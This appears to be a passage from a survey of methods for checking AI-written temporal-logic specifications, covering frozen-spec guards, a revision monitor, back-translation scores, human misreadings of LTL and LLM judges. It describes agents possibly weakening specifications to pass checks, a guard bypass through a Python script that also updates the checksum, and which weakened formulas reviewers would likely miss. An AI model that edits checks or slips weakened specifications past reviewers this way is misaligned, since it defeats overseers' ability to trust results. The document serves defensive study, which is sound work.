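Checking a formula against a reference does little good if the system that writes the formula can also edit the reference. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents write programs, proofs and specifications. The project treats every agent as if it might weaken a specification to get a passing result. A person reviews each specification to check that it matches the intent, and other agents search for counterexamples, which become permanent tests. The specification is then frozen, and the software environment blocks agents from editing it, though an agent that finds it unworkable can report a conflict with evidence.

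In a test with three seeded edits to frozen specifications, the guard at first missed two because it checked the editing tools but not ordinary shell commands that write to files. After a fix, it stopped all three. Philipp notes that the guard still runs under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could write to a file through a Python script and also update the stored checksum. He leaves stronger isolation to future work.

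Freezing preserves errors as well as sound rules. One specification in the project had six independent reviews, and four found faults, although the agents' own checking program had reported full success each time. Most of the agents and reviewers used the same language model, so they may also share blind spots that no review exposed.

### When a revision keeps the structure but fails where it matters

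Some specifications have to change after deployment. For example, a hospital that requires a documented response within a few minutes of every low-oxygen alarm may need to revise that rule if its staffing or equipment changes. In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, Lanotte (2026) studies a monitor that lets an AI system propose revisions to rules of the form "when the trigger occurs, the response must follow within a time window, with at least a given probability".

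The designer fixes a protected part of the trigger and a protected part of the response. A revision can change only the adaptive parts, the window and the required probability:

trigger = protected trigger ∨ adaptive trigger

response = protected response ∧ adaptive response

The polarity rule ensures that both adaptive parts can only strengthen the protected rule, so no revision can drop a protected trigger or the protected response. The window and the probability must stay within a range the designer has set, but they can increase or decrease within it.

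In one test, the rule covered all low-oxygen alarms, and the protected trigger was the subset that hospital protocol classes as critical. The AI system proposed widening the response window from [1,3] to [1,8]. Over 30,000 simulated alarms, responses arrived within the wider window 95.3% of the time, well above the required 90%. For critical alarms the figure was only 60.8%. They made up about a tenth of the total, so they barely affected the average:

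0.099 × 0.608 + 0.901 × 0.99 ≈ 0.952

The simulation used a success rate of 0.99 for the other alarms. The revision passed a check on the overall rate after 3,321 alarms, and its structure was intact throughout. A different proposal removed the protected response and immediately failed the structural check.

Lanotte's remedy is to require enough evidence for both rates. Once the monitor has selected a proposal, it collects fresh outcomes and computes a cautious lower estimate for all alarms and another for the protected ones. For q outcomes with an observed success rate p̂, the estimate is:

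L = p̂ − √(ln(1/δ_q) / 2q), where δ_q = 6δ / (π²q²)

δ is the permitted chance of error. The allowance δ_q shrinks as q grows, so the monitor can check the result after every outcome without exceeding δ in total. The revision takes effect only if both estimates reach their thresholds. In the alarm test, the wider window never satisfied this rule.

The rule's caution makes approval slow. With the settings in the paper's example, the monitor needs 928 protected triggers with no failures to show a 90% success rate on them. If protected triggers make up 1% of all triggers, that takes about 92,800 triggers in total. In another simulation, the true success rate on protected triggers was 92%, which meets the threshold, but the rule approved none of the 100 runs before the simulation ended.

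All the experiments are synthetic, including the alarms. A small statistical model proposed the revisions, ranking them by predicted overall success without access to the rate for protected triggers, so the failure occurred without an attacker. It is unknown how often this would happen in a real hospital or warehouse. The approval is also based on outcomes the monitor has already recorded, so it doesn't guarantee anything about later ones unless conditions stay the same.

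An inclusion test against the old rule would have rejected the wider window, because a longer response deadline weakens the rule. But it would also reject every other relaxation, including those the hospital needs, so the designer has to decide in advance which requirements may be relaxed.

### What the reference has to get right

These methods can detect a missing requirement only if the protected rules or example behaviours cover it. If the robot's only protected rule is G ¬z, an inclusion test accepts a specification without G(h → X s), and the robot can drive past people. Requirements can also be missed if no example trace contains a person, or if the designer leaves critical alarms out of the protected trigger. An attacker who can read the protected rules can see which requirements they omit.

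An attacker who can edit the list of protected rules can make the weakened specification pass by changing the stored rule to F ¬z. Relabelling one trace from "reject" to "accept" makes it pass a test set. The stored rules, the trace labels and the definitions of the propositions therefore need the same protection.

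## Reading the formula back: people and language models as reviewers

Protected rules and labelled traces help only if somebody has written them. Often the reviewer has only the operator's request in English and must decide whether the formula matches it. None of the studies in this section tested whether reviewers notice deliberately weakened formulas, so their results apply only indirectly to the robot's edits.

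### Putting the formula back into English

In back-translation, the formula is turned into English again, and a judge compares the result with the request. Because both are in English, the judge doesn't need to know temporal logic.

If the request is "never enter the exclusion zone" and the edited clause is F ¬z, a literal rendering of the clause is "at some moment, now or later, the robot is outside the exclusion zone", which is plainly not what the operator asked for. A fluent rendering is "the robot avoids the exclusion zone", and a judge who sees only that sentence will accept it. The same sentence could also describe G ¬z, FG ¬z or a ban that starts at delivery, so the judge cannot tell which of these the specification contains.

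A language model may well write that the robot must always stay out of an exclusion zone, even if the formula only requires it to be outside at some moment, because nearly everyone who mentions such a zone wants the robot to stay out. Replacing the names with placeholders, as in "At some moment, p2 does not hold", prevents the model from guessing the intent from them, but it also hides from reviewers that a formula uses the wrong proposition. A program that translates each operator into a set phrase can't guess either, but its sentences become hard to read when operators are nested.

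Back-translation can miss errors in two ways, even when the rendering is literal. First, if an attacker altered the request before translation, a faithful back-translation will match the altered version, so the judge needs the operator's original for comparison. Second, errors can cancel on the way back. If a model translates "until" as U and then U as "until", the sentences match even if the operator meant weak until, which doesn't require the second event to happen.

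### A score and a threshold

*SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses back-translation to decide whether to release or withhold a formula. GPT-5.2 translates the formula into English, with instructions to keep every placeholder and number and to add or drop nothing. GPT-5.4 then compares the translation with the request and rates it from 0 to 100 on each of logical structure, temporal operators, time constraints and overall meaning. The back-translation score is 1 minus the average rating (rescaled to 0–1), so a higher score means a more suspicious formula. A formula that doesn't parse scores 1.

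Their example of a rejected formula has its interval on the wrong operator. The instruction says that if p holds then q does, and that this "has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". The first formula below is the translator's and the second is the reference:

G[3,12](p → q)

G(p → G[3,12] q)

The back-translation reads the translator's formula correctly, as a rule that applies between 3 and 12 time units from now. The judge gave it 95, 70, 40 and 68, which makes a score of 0.318, and the tool withheld it. Neither formula implies the other. If p first holds at time 20, the translator's formula requires nothing, while the reference requires q from time 23 to 32. But if p holds only at time 5 and q fails only then, the reference is satisfied and the translator's formula is violated. (The English arguably fits the translator's version better. The benchmark contains 114 instructions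 that come with conflicting reference formulas, and no score based on the sentence alone can resolve those.)

In a made-up example, the judge might rate the robot's F ¬z 90, 10, 100 and 20 after a literal rendering, for a score of 0.45. The third rating is 100 because the prompt requires full marks for time constraints when neither sentence has any. After a fluent rendering, the ratings might be 100, 95, 100 and 95, for a score of 0.025. The paper's accepted examples that use the same prompts score about 0.04.

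A second score measures consistency. The translator translates the request five times, and the score is 1 minus the share of the largest group of equivalent formulas. Wang and colleagues average the two scores, which helps with unintentional errors because the translator tends to produce different formulas when it is uncertain. But averaging works against the reviewer if somebody edits the formula after translation. The five fresh translations of "never enter the exclusion zone" would probably all be G ¬z, so the consistency score would be 0 and averaging would lower the overall score from 0.45 to 0.225. Comparing the edited formula with those five translations would expose the edit, but the consistency score doesn't include that comparison.

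### What the conformal guarantee promises

To choose the threshold, Wang and colleagues use conformal risk control, a statistical method that needs no model of how errors arise. It takes n calibration examples whose correct formulas are known and a budget α for errors. The threshold is the highest score at which

(wrong formulas accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 examples and a budget of 10%, the threshold can let through at most 19 wrong formulas. A budget of 0.1% would need at least 999 examples, with no wrong formulas let through.

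The tool guarantees that, on average, a new request has at most an α chance of producing a formula that is both wrong and accepted. This is a share of all requests, including those for which the tool withholds the formula. For STL, with all difficulty levels combined and α set to 10%, the tool accepted 34.7% of formulas. If wrong, accepted formulas made up the full 10% of requests, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong. That is better than the translator's error rate of 48%, but far too high for an operator to treat an accepted formula as safe.

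Within the same budget, the tool could have accepted 62% of those formulas with a perfect score and 21% by accepting at random. The real score is closer to random.

The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 as translator, with a separate threshold for each difficulty level and a budget of 10%.

| Language and number of propositions | Wrong before the check | Wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|
| STL, at most 2 | 42.3% | 6.9% |
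| STL, 3 | 43.4% | 9.7% |
| STL, 4 or more | 55.1% | 9.4% |
| LTL, at most 2 | 64.9% | none, because it accepted nothing |
| LTL, 3 | 50.3% | 7.7% |
| LTL, 4 or more | 50.3% | 9.8% |

The shortest LTL formulas were the hardest to check, and they also most resemble the robot's individual clauses. Of the errors in these formulas, 52.9% were confused operators and 41.9% were wrong scope or nesting. When one right and one wrong formula were picked at random, the back-translation score ranked the wrong one as more suspicious only 55.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 80.3% for LTL formulas with four or more propositions, but their errors were more varied. So the best available data suggest that a swapped operator in a short clause is close to the worst case for this method, even when the prompt asks for a literal rendering.

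The guarantee also assumes that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new case is then no more likely to be an accepted error than any of the calibration examples. An attacker can break this assumption by trying many edits and keeping one that reads well in English, whereas the calibration errors are honest mistakes. If every incoming formula were F ¬z with a fluent back-translation, the tool could accept all of them, and the 10% budget would no longer hold.

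Wang and colleagues add a filter that withholds unusual requests before translation. It represents each request as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measures the distance to the nearest requests in a reference set. One test kept the budget at 10% but drew the test requests from a different difficulty level than the calibration requests. With the filter, the share of accepted errors was within the budget for five of the six mismatched pairs and 15.1% for the other. Two of the three matched pairs also exceeded the budget, at 11.0% and 13.7%, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatch very cleanly. An edit made after translation would still get past the filter, because the filter reads only the request.

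Wang and colleagues contrast their tool with ConformalNL2LTL, which Sundarsingh and colleagues presented in 2025. ConformalNL2LTL builds the formula through a series of questions and passes the uncertain ones to a stronger model or to the user. It guarantees a certain rate of correct translations, but the guarantee doesn't cover later changes to the formula.

### How well people read LTL

A person could skip the back-translation and read the formula directly. Two members of a Brown University research group attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while briefly introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This led to a study by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), *Little Tricky Logic*, which tested what people misunderstand about LTL.

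The study had four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students wrote questions for one another and answered them, so that the material would reflect learners' difficulties as well as the experts' expectations. The best questions went to 57 students a year later and then to 29 researchers with some LTL experience. The questions in these rounds were about a panel with three coloured lights. In the last round, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud on questions about a locomotive.

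| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | about 12% wrong | about 3% wrong | about 14% wrong |
| put a formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| write a formula for an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

The figures for traces come from adding up the errors listed in the paper. Reading a formula was easier than writing one, but even the researchers misread about one short formula in seven. They had no solver, and nobody had told them that a formula might be faulty.

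Several of the misconceptions would each hide a particular edit, because a reader with that misconception would think the original and edited formulas mean the same thing. The table shows the number of wrong answers on the task of translating formulas into English, with the groups in the same order as above.

| What the reader believes | Wrong answers | Edit it would hide |
|---|---|---|
| "until" doesn't require its second condition ever to hold | 26, 2, 6 | l U o becomes l W o |
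| a rule without G still applies at every moment | 13, 5, 4 | G(h → X s) becomes h → X s |
| a condition applies one or more steps earlier or later than it does | 18, 3, 3 | G(h → X s) becomes G(h → s) |
| the first condition of "until" must stop when the second begins | 15, 1, 5 | l U (o ∧ ¬l) becomes l U o |

The second row also includes some readers who overlooked a G, but adding one that wasn't there was more common. The paper's text gives a higher count, 9 of the 11 students, for the last group in the first row.

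Another misconception is that F refers to the first time something happens. People who hold it read "eventually always red" as a promise that once the light turns red, it stays red. Three of the 57 students and one of the 11 judged traces this way. Four researchers made a similar assumption when they wrote formulas, and Greenman and colleagues have seen it in a published robotics paper. Such a reader would take FG ¬z to mean that the robot stays outside the zone from the first moment it is outside. Because the robot starts outside, that is the same as G ¬z, so the reader would miss the edit.

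Some readers also assumed that the condition of an "if" would come true. Given a formula about what happens after the red light comes on, they described a light that blinks forever, although the light may never come on. Readers who make the same assumption could miss the narrowing of h to h ∧ z, because they would picture the rule in action without checking whether its condition can ever hold. Greenman and colleagues suggest that asking for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it might have prevented the error about the red light.

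The study offers some reassurance about the edit from G ¬z to F ¬z, since at most one of the 427 English answers confused "always", "eventually" and "until" with one another. But Greenman and colleagues attribute this to their choice of questions, and a reviewer skimming forty clauses is in a different position from a student answering five questions.

Writing operators as English words doesn't solve the problem. One version of the survey used "after" for X, and several students wrote "red after not red", as they would in English. The tool silently put an "and" at each space, so it accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. The developers of Alloy, the modelling language involved, agreed to change that rule.

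### Giving the reviewer less to read

People made fewer errors with traces than with formulas, which supports showing them traces instead. The difficulty is that there can be many traces to review. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a translator designed to keep that number small.

ARTEMIS first has a language model write the requirement in FRETish, a restricted form of English in which each sentence has a fixed translation into temporal logic. One aircraft requirement becomes "while !standby & support & !fail, upon limit, at next point pullup", where "!" means "not" and "&" means "and". In FRETish, "upon limit" applies when the limit condition first becomes true, while "whenever limit" applies every time it is true. If the robot's rule said "upon" instead of "whenever", the robot could stop once as a person arrived and then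 drive on beside them. A reader who didn't know the definitions might see nothing wrong with the rule.

The user then checks how the tool has split the requirement into fragments. In one rejected example, no fragment covered the phrase about the pilot not being in control, so the user could see that a condition was missing. This step, which resembles the matched fragments in nl2spec, is the most direct check for omissions in any of these tools. Mendoza and colleagues consider the effort negligible but did not measure how often people overlook an uncovered phrase.

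Next, ARTEMIS generates traces for one fragment at a time. When the user is deciding what "shall latch an autopilot pullup" means, the traces show only whether the pull-up is on or off at each step.

Finally, the tool chooses each trace so that about half of the remaining candidates allow it. Suppose the candidates for "never enter the zone" are G ¬z, FG ¬z, GF ¬z and F ¬z. The tool could start with a trace in which the robot is inside the zone in every second state, forever. Only GF ¬z and F ¬z allow this trace, so the user eliminates both by rejecting it. A second trace, with the robot inside in states 3 and 4 only, separates G ¬z from FG ¬z. Two answers are enough, whereas comparing the candidates in pairs could take three.

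The saving grows with the number of candidates. Mendoza and colleagues tested their tool, ARTEMIS, on 218 requirements from a ventilator, aircraft systems, robots and other sources. ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 traces for a requirement, while LTLTalk, an earlier tool that compares pairs of candidates, needed up to 93. On average, LTLTalk needed 1.74 times as many traces as ARTEMIS. Each ARTEMIS trace contained an average of 3.3 variables.

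In this test, a program rather than a person accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so every answer was right. One wrong answer is enough to discard the correct formula. If a reviewer misjudges 3% of traces, as the 29 researchers in the LTL survey did, the chance of 11 correct answers in a row is about 72%. At a 12% error rate, it falls to about 25%. These estimates assume that errors are independent and that judging a trace against an English sentence is as hard as judging it against a formula. The second assumption may be too pessimistic.

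The tool also stops querying the user when one candidate is left. If altered text led the translator to write only FG ¬z, GF ¬z and F ¬z, rejecting the first run above would leave FG ¬z, and ARTEMIS would adopt it without showing the user a run that the formula allows. Missing candidates are a practical concern, because for 14.2% of the requirements, 1,000 attempts by the translator produced no formula that the experts considered plausible. Mendoza and colleagues added the experts' formulas to the list for the test of effort.

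### Language models that judge formulas

A language model can also judge a formula directly. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, compared six such judges with human experts. The formulas were in a logic that extends temporal logic with statements about what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. Each judge saw a translator's formula and a correct one, and decided whether the two meant the same thing. This is easier than reviewing a formula without a correct one to compare it with.

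Two experts independently labelled 599 of the translations and agreed on all but three. The judges did much worse when measured against the 598 labels the experts settled on.

| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
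| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

The sample deliberately included many cases on which the judges disagreed, so agreement on a typical sample would be higher. The ranking is still surprising, because GPT-5.4 was the study's best translator but one of its worst judges. Both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 rejected formulas that differed from the correct one only in the name of a proposition, such as "patient_discharged" instead of "discharged".

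For safety, the direction of a judge's errors matters more than its overall agreement with experts, because letting a weakened formula through is worse than wasting a reviewer's time on a correct one. Among the labelled cases that Llama accepted and both GPT-5 models rejected, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times but considered the formula wrong 26 times. Llama is the better choice for Aruta and colleagues, who want an accurate estimate of translation quality, but a safety reviewer might prefer to run a strict judge as well and look at what it rejects. A new name can also change a formula's meaning, since "in_zone" may refer to a different zone from z.

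These results do not carry over directly to SCP-NL2TL, although it also uses GPT-5.4 as a judge. Its judge compares English sentences that contain fixed placeholders, so it has no renamed propositions to reject.

### Which edits a reviewer would probably notice

The table applies to a reviewer who has the request at hand and doesn't suspect tampering. The entries for traces also apply only if the correct formula is among the candidates. "D" marks a cell based on data from a related task, because none of the data comes from a test with planted edits. "R" marks a cell based on reasoning alone.

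| Edit | Person reads the formula | Model judges a literal back-translation | Person judges traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬z becomes F ¬z | likely (D) | uncertain (D) | likely (R) |
| G ¬z becomes FG ¬z | uncertain (D) | uncertain (D) | likely (R) |
| l U o becomes l W o | unlikely for students, uncertain for experts (D) | unlikely if both become "until" (R) | likely (R) |
| G(h → X s) loses its G | uncertain (D) | uncertain (D) | likely (R) |
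| X s becomes F s | likely (R) | uncertain (D) | likely (R) |
| h becomes h ∧ z | uncertain (R) | likely (R) | likely (R) |
| 2 seconds becomes 20 | likely if the request gives the number (R) | likely if the request gives the number (R) | likely if the request gives the number (R) |
| interval moves to another operator | uncertain (R) | likely (D, one example) | likely (R) |
| zone clause deleted | uncertain (R) | likely (R) | likely (R) |
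| zone sentence removed from the request as well | unlikely (R) | unlikely (R) | unlikely (R) |
| software narrows the meaning of z | unlikely (R) | unlikely (R) | unlikely (R) |
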